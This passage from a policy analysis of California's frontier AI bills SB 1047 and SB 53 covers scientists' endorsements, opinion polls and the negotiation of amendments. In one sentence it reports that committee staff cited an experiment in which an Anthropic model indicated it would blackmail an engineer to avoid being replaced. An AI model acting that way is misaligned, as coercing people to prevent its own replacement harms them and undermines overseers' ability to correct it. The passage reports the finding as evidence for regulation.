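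Read literally, the guidance clause required each frontier developer to adopt every relevant precaution that a comparable developer took. One cautious company could therefore have raised the legal standard for all of them. If the companies had relaxed their practices together, this part of the standard would have fallen.

The definition also included standards from academics and nonprofits, but only if relevant experts "commonly or generally recognized" them, whereas a developer's practice counted because the developer followed it. The Frontier Model Division could have offset the companies' advantage because its guidance was also binding. Developers therefore had a strong reason to care whether the bill kept the new regulator, which legislators later removed.

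The companies' early influence on the bill did not mean they agreed to it. Wiener complained in 2025 that the heads of the major labs had promised in Congress, in Seoul and at the White House to do safety testing, and that "now they all hate" the idea of putting it in statute. "All" is an exaggeration, since Anthropic had offered to support the bill if it was amended. A company can intend to keep a promise and still oppose a law that enforces it, especially one that, like the February text, would make it certify its safety judgements under penalty of perjury.

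## Scientists as endorsers, witnesses and opponents

Researchers took part in the SB 1047 campaign by supplying quotations for press releases, writing to officials, arguing in the press and advising legislators privately. Legislative staff also drew on their work to explain why California might need such a law. None of the accounts of the bill's drafting, however, credits a university scientist with a particular clause. Eminent scientists also opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

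### The case that Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig made

Bengio and Hinton backed SB 1047 from the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and his office's February 2024 press release included statements from both. Hinton called the bill a "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called it "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators".

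On 7 August 2024, Bengio and Hinton wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses with two other professors, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School. TIME had the letter as an exclusive. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The four stressed that developers would need no licence or permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be automatically liable for a catastrophe. They thought catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and they particularly praised the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

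The four pointed out that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters to another state, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California. They also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company would have to pay for tests and lawyers even if the danger were imaginary. Three of them could speak with authority on what AI might do, and the fourth, Lessig, is a legal scholar, but none is an authority on whether startups would leave the state.

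Bengio followed the letter with an article in Fortune on 15 August, *Yoshua Bengio* (2024). He endorsed the bill while supporting "additional key amendments" to meet industry's concerns. Fortune disclosed at the end that Wiener's office had facilitated the article. Bengio had held these views for some time, but the article's timing and placement were part of Wiener's campaign for the bill.

### Who testified

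Scientists had a smaller part in the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June 2024. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), each side could call two main witnesses for two minutes each. Wiener gave both places to sponsors, who were represented by Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice and Ari Kagan, a startup founder speaking for Economic Security California Action. He also brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR, to answer technical questions. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

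The opponents called a lobbyist for CalChamber and a speaker from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, who acknowledged that the bill would not cover the company's current model. Wiener cited scientists' support himself, telling the committee that "some of the inventors of what we now think of as AI" supported the bill, but he did not name them.

### The research that committee staff cited

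Committee analyses gave more space to scientists' views. In the analysis for the 2 April 2024 hearing, Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted in full the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and noted that Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. They also quoted a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which Russell had signed and which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

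Staff then used this material to answer an opponent, the Chamber of Progress, which had written that SB 1047 dealt with "imagined threats" that had "no basis in reality". Staff replied that this claim contradicted public statements by industry leaders and leading academics, and quoted the extinction statement, Hinton and Bengio as proof.

The scientists' words clearly reached legislators in a document meant to inform their votes, but they are weaker as independent support for the bill. The extinction statement came from the Center whose lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047, and the quotations from Hinton and Bengio matched those in Wiener's press release word for word. Agreement about the danger also did not guarantee support for the bill. Sam Altman signed the statement, but his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047.

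By the time of SB 53, committee staff had much more research to cite. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection organised their account of the risks around Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, taking from it the categories of malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as job losses and market concentration. They also quoted its description of an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act on limited evidence may take precautions that prove useless, while those who wait for better evidence may act too late.

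The analysis also described experiments. In one, MIT students with no specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. In a third, one of Anthropic's models indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Staff again cited the extinction statement, along with a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, but added that experts disagreed considerably about rogue AI and that the evidence was small but growing.

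The two analyses came from different committees, so differences between their staff may explain some of the contrast. Still, SB 53's supporters could point to experiments and a large scientific review, and had less need to rely on famous signatures. Staff described all three of the report's risk categories, but SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risks, which leaves out most of the systemic ones, so the research did not determine what the bill covered.

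### The academic case against SB 1047

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the most influential academic criticism of the bill on 6 August 2024. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), she argued that the bill would punish developers, "shackle" open-source development and cripple academic research, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

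Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who founded the Google Brain research group, objected to the bill's whole approach. He told KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography made without the subject's consent.

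Other academics signed *Open Letter*, a public request for a veto, in September 2024. It lists 228 signatories, though at least four names appear twice. Most worked at startups, investment firms and think tanks, and nine gave their occupation as professor. The academics who signed included Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and LeCun. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

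Li's best-known argument was that the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would make programmers hesitate to build on downloaded open models, because someone might later delete them. Bengio replied that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control, an exception designed for open-source developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, made the same point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Bengio and Marcus were right about the text, which the Assembly privacy committee had amended seven weeks before Li's article appeared.

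Her broader worry is harder to dismiss, and some signatories of the veto letter shared it. They feared that companies would stop releasing models because they could not control what other people did with them. In personal messages added to the letter, Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development" of models that researchers need, including for work on AI safety, and Ganguli asked Newsom not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models".

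The bill partly addressed this by making anyone who spent at least $10 million to fine-tune, or further train, someone else's model responsible for the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that Wiener saw this threshold as a response to the open-source community. But people can usually strip the safeguards from an open model for far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to consider that risk.

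Bengio acknowledged that the bill could affect open models, writing that for models much more advanced than today's, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and he gave the example of one that people were already using to generate child sexual abuse material. He and the opponents therefore agreed that the bill might stop some open releases, but disagreed about whether that would be a loss or the purpose of the law. Ng's alternative, regulating uses, works best when the authorities can find the user and repair the harm, but they may be unable to do either after an attack with a biological weapon.

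Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but feared that they would cross it if governments gave universities the computing power she thought they needed. A model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million, so any single university was unlikely to train one soon. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a more realistic example. He told Fortune's Sharon Goldman, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, which help outsiders understand the technology.

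Li called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, the bill's planned public computing cluster. The omission was strange, even though CalCompute had no guaranteed funding and so would not have fully met her request.

Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold its original developer liable as well. This was too broad, because the developer would be liable only if it had failed in its own duties. Marcus noted that the developer only had to take "reasonable safeguards" against severe harms. Wiener overstated his side too. Goldman quotes him as insisting in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but according to KQED, the state could sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe until a later amendment removed that power.

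The opponents' better point was that nobody could be sure what a court would consider reasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had made a similar criticism in April, calling the bill's language "arguably overly vague". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that large companies could set up compliance systems more easily than startups. He thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments. His criticism was narrower than Li's and closer to the bill's text.

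### Letters from the developers' own employees

On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Their support differs from a professor's because they could have seen how the companies test their models and how seriously managers take the results. The current employees also took a risk by signing. OpenAI had formally opposed the bill less than three weeks earlier, so any current employee of the company who signed was publicly contradicting their employer.

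The signatories were volunteers and made up a small fraction of the companies' staff, so the letter shows that some insiders were worried, but not what most of their colleagues thought. By the end of the month, the three sponsors were claiming the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They didn't mention that some of these people had already left the companies.

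A few employees took the other side. One person from OpenAI, one from Google and three from Meta signed the veto letter. The OpenAI signatory was Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Did scientific advice change a clause?

Wiener, the bill's author, credited different people for SB 1047 depending on the criticism he was answering. He told KQED that he had amended it on advice from safety groups, academics, startups and developers such as Anthropic, but he named no academic and no clause. In May, under attack online, he credited himself and his team. After the veto, in a reply to Newsom that rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence, he said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it.

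Bengio's remark about the requirements he had "recommended to legislators" is the best evidence that a leading scientist gave private advice. He did not say what he recommended or to whom. The word "toward" suggests that the bill fell short of what he wanted.

Ng failed to change SB 1047's basic approach, and the bill regulated models rather than their uses until the end. He told Goldman that he had spoken to Wiener and given him feedback, and that the later changes did not respond to it. Li's influence on the text is less clear. The limit on the Attorney General's power to sue came after her article, but CalChamber had already complained about liability and penalties in June, so the timing is weak evidence that she caused it.

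The Future of Life Institute's advice is easier to trace because it was specific. In its letter supporting SB 1047, the institute asked for independent audits. Senate staff quoted the request in April and suggested that Wiener consider it, and Goldman reported in July that the bill required annual audits. This sequence does not prove that the letter caused the change. The institute also asked Wiener to drop the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, but he was still describing a $500 million threshold to the Assembly committee in June.

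### What an endorsement can change

Scientists' support made it hard for opponents to dismiss the bill as a fringe concern. When Ng and others called the risks hypothetical, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund could answer that "a lot of really eminent scientists" were worried. But opponents only had to show that scientists disagreed, not win the scientific argument. One signatory of the veto letter, an associate at an investment firm, argued that there was "enough disagreement" among experts to justify a pause in regulating.

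Politicians on both sides cited scientists for support, and the most visible example helped the bill's opponents. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who opposed the bill had sided with Li. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who was critical of the veto, writes in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Pelosi's statement and the congressional letter both prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Lovely adds that neither the politicians nor Fortune mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. As with Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, this is relevant to her incentives but doesn't show whether she was right.

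Trade associations also helped spread the academic objections. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Li's article the day after it appeared, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, listed individual researchers as "issue experts" alongside the industry groups that opposed the bill. A professor's objection was useful to these associations because the professor did not appear to be speaking for a company.

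The sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among the bill's supporters. That number and the nine professors on the veto letter are weak evidence of the balance of scientific opinion, because each side gathered its own signatures. Newsom vetoed the bill although two Turing Award winners supported it, and then chose Li to help lead his working group. This suggests that he valued her judgement, but not that her article changed his mind. He may have chosen her because she had already reached the conclusion he preferred.

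### From SB 53 to 2026

Wiener's office again used academic endorsements when SB 53 reached the governor in September 2025. Its press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quotes Russell, Jessica Newman of Berkeley and Clark Barrett, co-director of Stanford's Center for AI Safety. Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, a comparison he and his co-signers had used for SB 1047. The release does not quote Bengio or Hinton. Bengio's best-documented contribution to SB 53 is the scientific report that committee staff relied on.

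Wiener's office also used Li's reputation in the release, naming the "godmother of AI" first among the leaders of Newsom's working group, although the group had not endorsed any specific legislation. A year earlier, the opponents had relied heavily on her reputation.

Bengio and Hinton were more visible in New York. TechCrunch named both as champions of the RAISE Act when the state's legislature passed it in June 2025. In California they joined Russell and Lessig in signing a letter supporting SB 813, the certification bill. The AI policy nonprofit Fathom published the letter, in which the signatories called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Despite their support, the legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025, though it did pass SB 53.

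In their 2024 letter, the four argued that California should act because Congress was gridlocked. By September 2026, Hinton was making his case to members of Congress as well, in a briefing.

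## Commissioning and reading opinion polls on the bills

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both used opinion polls to show legislators whether voters wanted the bill. They published at least seven between May and September 2024, with support ranging from 28% to 78%. Much of the difference came from how the pollsters described the bill.

### What campaigns do with a poll

Campaigns use polls mainly to persuade politicians that voting for a bill is safe, or that opposing it would hurt them politically. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter AI regulation, writes in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* that it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to use polling to build relationships with them. In February 2026 it surveyed ten House districts and 3,969 likely voters in eight states, which it called battlegrounds in *New Polling*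 (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, polled Congressman Jay Obernolte's constituents about his federal bill on state AI laws and reported that 56% opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk.

In New York, Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025 and reported that 84% supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. In *NEW POLL*, the firm's head, Matthew Shelter (2025), told legislators that voters would reward them for backing the bill, and added that Governor Hochul's approval rating had risen to 54%. The website labelled his article sponsored content. Shelter did not print the exact question or say who had paid for the poll.

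Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 publicized polls shortly before decisions on the bill. Economic Security Project Action, the national counterpart of the Californian sponsor, released *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) on 18 September, while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. Fortune (2024) repeated the figure as "nearly 80%" when it reported the veto. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, got its own poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, as Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. Senator Wiener's office also referred to polls, claiming "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* without naming one.

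### The seven polls on SB 1047

The campaign's best-known figures were that 77% of Californians supported mandatory safety testing and 86% considered the issue a priority. Both come from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm's memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect identifies the client as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The firm reached voters by cell phone, by landline and online, in English and Spanish.

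The proposal that 77% supported would make companies test their systems and add reasonable safeguards if tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe. It would let the Attorney General hold companies accountable if they failed to do so. The 86% were answering a different question, about how important it was for California to develop AI safety regulations at all. The memo says the "vast majority" of voters called this "a very high priority", but only 61% chose "very important".

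The AI Policy Institute ran four of the other polls. The first, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), presented arguments from both sides before asking for a view in July. The institute wrote the questions for the last poll, in September, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The poll that CalChamber promoted came from the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), by the firm's partner Adam Rosenblatt, includes the questions but does not name a client.

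| Dates in 2024 | Paid for or published by | Sample and margin of error | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Promoted by CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
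| Late August | AI Policy Institute | Statewide, size not given | 70% | Not given |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

*Californians Want Controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024) reported that support rose over time, but the evidence for this is thin. The increase from 59% to 65% is smaller than the two surveys' combined margin of error, about seven points. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, while the undecided share fell from 22% to 10%. Among individual provisions, support rose from 74% to 83% for safety measures and from 70% to 80% for liability. Californians may have learned about the bill in the four weeks between surveys, but such a uniform increase could also come from a change in the sample or the questions.

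### How the wording moved the result

Three of the polls asked likely California voters about what was supposedly the same bill:

| What respondents learned | David Binder Research, for a sponsor | Bold Decision, promoted by CalChamber | AI Policy Institute with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies building the "most powerful AI systems" | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
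| What they must do | Test before release and add reasonable safeguards | Carry out orders from "state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify compliance |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | A new agency, with fines of tens of millions of dollars | A new state board and the Attorney General |
| The danger from AI | Biological weapons, power cuts and financial disruption | Not mentioned | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to supporters |
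| The cost of the bill | Not mentioned | Companies, investment and jobs could leave | Concentrated power and harm to open-source AI, according to opponents |
| Support | 77% | 28% | 62% |

The sponsor's description was one-sided but resembled the bill, while Bold Decision's was misleading. The bill allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, but only for developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which ruled out small startups. By the time CalChamber promoted the poll, legislators had also removed the proposed agency, although a state board remained. Wiener called Bold Decision's description a "push poll question", meaning one designed to change opinions instead of measuring them. A CalChamber representative replied that the wording came directly from the bill.

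The September poll is the most informative, because a supporter and a critic had agreed on the questions and it measured the effect of adding more arguments. After the initial description, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After reading a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. The pollsters then named people and organisations on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk for the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and many AI startups against it. Agreement with the supporters fell to 48%, and agreement with the opponents rose to 33%. Naming famous scientists therefore did not increase the bill's support when voters also saw who opposed it, though the poll can't separate the effect of the names from that of the arguments printed beside them.

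In David Binder Research's poll, by contrast, support rose from 77% to 82% when the pollster added only a description of the bill's core provisions. Together, the polls suggest that between half and two thirds of Californian voters favoured SB 1047 once they had seen both sides' arguments.

### Other ways a poll can mislead

Most respondents had probably not thought about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, after answering eleven questions about the bill, 52% of respondents wanted Newsom to sign it, 14% wanted a veto, and 34% were still unsure. The national YouGov poll found 80% for signing and 20% for a veto, but it offered no "not sure" option. Excluding undecided respondents from the July poll gives 79% for signing, so the two results are much closer than they look.

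People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters present to them, regardless of the content. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a poll about a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Of those polled, 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines". When asked about the proposal itself, 59% opposed it.

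Earlier questions can influence later answers. Just before its question on SB 1047, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. TechNet (2025) raised the possibility of China winning the AI race before asking whether a single national standard was important.

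Campaigns also choose what to publish and what to put first. CalChamber gave its result to Politico first and posted the full questions later the same day. Rosenblatt's summary says that voters "express great concern" about the effect of laws like SB 1047 on innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions he printed measured that concern. Respondents had only read that "some say" companies would leave. The AI Policy Institute's July release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, put tech workers in its headline and claimed that support was "even higher" among independents, although it was 51% among independents and 59% overall.

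### Working out a margin of error

The margin of error covers none of these problems. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gives enough detail about the national YouGov poll to check its figure of 3.1 points. The full formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √(1 + CV²)

Here p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people interviewed. YouGov weighted its respondents to make the sample resemble the electorate, and CV measures how uneven those weights are. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence level.

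1. Pollsters usually set p at 50%, which gives the largest margin. With n at 1,136, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,136) is 0.029, or 2.9 points.
2. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so CV is 0.37 and √(1 + 0.37²) is 1.07.
3. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 3.1 points.

For the 78% who supported the bill, the same formula gives a margin of 2.6 points, or a range of roughly 75% to 81%. If YouGov repeated the poll many times with new samples drawn the same way, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.6 points of their average.

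The formula for the margin of error does not account for question wording, so YouGov would have reported the same 3.1 points for this sample if it had used Bold Decision's description of the bill. According to the toplines, the margin also leaves out errors such as bias in who joins an online panel. Sampling error cannot explain the 49-point gap between the May poll and Bold Decision's, because their combined margin is under five points. It also cannot explain the September drop from 62% to 48%, because the same people answered both questions.

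The formula is still useful for judging a sample's quality. The AI Policy Institute's July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points, which is large for 1,000 people. That margin implies that heavy weighting left the survey with about as much information as 355 equally weighted interviews.

### Polls on federal preemption

Voters seemed to want opposite things when asked who should regulate AI. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development and 24% wanted states to set their own, "after learning about" such laws. Morning Consult surveyed about 2,000 people for that poll on 3–4 June 2025. TechNet got almost the same result, 75%, from 1,978 registered voters in November. Its chief executive, Moore (2025), cited the June figure in an article urging Congress to act.

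The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against preemption, commissioned YouGov to survey 763 people who had voted in 2024. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports the result, dated 18 June 2025. Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media in May and also found a majority against the ten-year moratorium. That November, the Institute for Family Studies again reported three-to-one opposition, this time to adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

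These results are compatible, because a voter can want one national standard and still object to Congress blocking state laws before that standard exists. Common Sense Media reported that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer respondents cannot give when they must choose between national and state policy.

### Polls by organisations with no stake in a bill

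YouGov asked its own question on 26 November 2025, in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states*, and got 14,928 responses. The question mentioned neither China nor children. None of the five answers drew more than 30% of responses, and the two most popular together drew only half. Opinion was therefore much less settled than either campaign's polls implied.

Other independent surveys asked about AI more generally. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that Republicans and Democrats agree on regulating AI. Of the 810 New York residents Siena interviewed in March 2026 for *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, 43% thought AI's disadvantages were too great, 37% thought its advantages outweighed them, and 19% didn't know. These surveys are consistent with voters being wary of AI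 and open to regulation, but neither asked about a frontier AI bill, so they can't confirm the 77% in California or the 84% in New York.

GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported on a July 2026 poll about bills pending in Massachusetts. At least 82% of respondents thought AI could create serious risks without safeguards, though 61% used AI tools at least monthly.

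### Did a poll change a vote or a clause?

No legislator or governor appears to have credited a poll with changing a vote or a clause in these bills, and the dates give little reason to think one did. The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, while David Binder Research was still conducting interviews for the sponsors' poll, so that poll cannot have influenced the vote. When the Senate voted again in late August, after several favourable polls, nine senators voted against the bill. The opposition campaign had grown by then, so the increase doesn't show that the polls backfired, but they didn't prevent it.

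The amendments offer a more direct test, because the AI Policy Institute's poll of 4–5 August asked voters about changes that Anthropic had requested:

- 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.
- 56% wanted to keep the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it.
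- 69% wanted broad whistleblower protections, and 17% wanted narrow ones.

On 15 August Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division. Maria Bustamante, summarising the bill in IRIS, a European legal newsletter, attributes that round of amendments to "industry advice". A later version also limited enforcement before harm occurred. On both points the legislature moved towards Anthropic's position and away from that of the majority in the poll. Wiener had some reason to discount that majority, since respondents did not have to weigh a stricter bill against the risk that no bill would pass.

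Newsom vetoed the bill eleven days after the sponsors announced that 80% of voters wanted him to sign it. In New York, the 84% poll had been available to Hochul for six months when she proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The poll may have made an outright veto less attractive to her, but she still tried to replace the text that respondents supported.

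No published poll seems to have named SB 53 before it passed. The *California AI Compass*, a more general survey, found that Californians trusted the state government more than the federal government to act on AI, though many feared that the industry had already captured their legislators.

The strongest case for polls having some influence is the US Senate's 99–1 vote in summer 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. About a month earlier, Common Sense Media had published a poll in which 52% of respondents said the ban made them less likely to support the bill. But the group had also brought together 77 organisations against the ban, so the poll's effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the campaign. Polls did not always win even a public commitment from politicians. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position on preemption days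 after a poll showed that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose it, according to Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*.

Politicians can ignore polls like these because few people base their vote on AI. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less salient than other political issues. In its July survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who supported SB 1047 and 16% said less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference. Even that probably overstates the effect, since the question followed twelve others about the bill. In New York, Beacon Research reported that 64% were more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the RAISE Act. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies also reported that Americans said they would vote against candidates over AI. But this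 is easy to say in a survey about AI, and on election day voters also have to consider housing, prices and crime.

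## Negotiating the amendments to SB 1047

SB 1047 changed most in the summer of 2024, after the Senate passed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The Assembly privacy committee restructured the bill in June. On 15 August Senator Scott Wiener accepted another large set of changes, many of which Anthropic had requested in July.

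### The committee's rewrite in June

The committee removed the limited duty exemption after CalChamber complained that developers could not test an untrained model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also argued that the whole bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

Staff also doubted that 10^26 operations would remain the right threshold. Better data and designs might make models trained with less computing dangerous, or models trained with that much might turn out to be harmless. The bill therefore let the proposed Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold from 2027, but not the separate cost threshold of $100 million, so only the legislature could extend the bill to cheaper models.

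Staff worried more about fine-tuning. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model until someone else had trained them with another 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. According to leaked figures that staff treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could start to change a model's behaviour. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining by other people, and they gave the Division power to adjust this threshold too.

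The amendments would require developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The earlier text had provided for accrediting auditors but let developers choose whether to hire one. Because the Division would now decide which models the bill covered and who could audit them, the committee put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one.

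The committee also closed some loopholes. For example, a developer could have copied its model onto different hardware and claimed that the copy was an exempt "derivative". Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. Staff thought this might only require them to try not to, so the committee replaced it with a clear prohibition.

Two other changes, which staff left out of their opening summary, relaxed the bill. The committee deleted the ban on training a model while an unreasonable risk remained. It also required developers only to consider official guidance rather than follow it, and dropped the rule that could have required every developer to match the precautions of its most cautious competitor.

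### Who was behind the June changes

Committee staff are the most likely to have written the June text. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says that her staff had been sending emails long into the night and that the committee wanted a bill people could understand and follow. Wiener thanked them and accepted their amendments. CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, was still reviewing the text when she testified, so her organisation probably did not help write it.

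CalChamber's written objections influenced the committee, but often not in the direction CalChamber wanted. Daylami called the amendments the most substantial so far but said they did very little about CalChamber's fundamental concerns. She also objected to the power over the thresholds that the committee had just given the Division.

The sponsors' influence on the amendments is less well documented. Staff cited them and Wiener as saying that one exemption, for harms about as easy to cause without an advanced model, was meant to cover information that people could easily find elsewhere. Staff pointed out that it might also cover a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could have used a knife, and they narrowed it. Among outside groups, the Future of Life Institute has the best-documented claim to credit for the audits, because it had asked for them in the spring.

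Wiener also promised the committee that he would restructure enforcement, expand whistleblower protections, move CalCompute into the state's university system and work out the board's responsibilities. At the hearing, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the Division and suggested giving it fewer tasks. Wiener replied that he expected further changes to the Division. This was five weeks before Anthropic's letter, so some of the August amendments were already planned.

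### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic supported what it called the bill's "safety core", the principle that frontier developers should have safety frameworks, be honest about them and have a reason to make them work. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred.

The argument was mostly about who knew enough to write the rules. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety framework, the first in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic thought that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily get the rules wrong, and that developers would then have to spend their effort on the wrong precautions. It proposed a different arrangement:

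1. Any developer that spends more than $100 million on training a model must publish a safety framework, but the company decides what goes into it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state enforces only honesty. It checks that companies publish their frameworks and don't misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. After a catastrophe, the developer shares liability if its framework fell short of best practice or relevant standards and this materially contributed to the disaster, even if somebody else misused the model.

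In its detailed requests, Anthropic also let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

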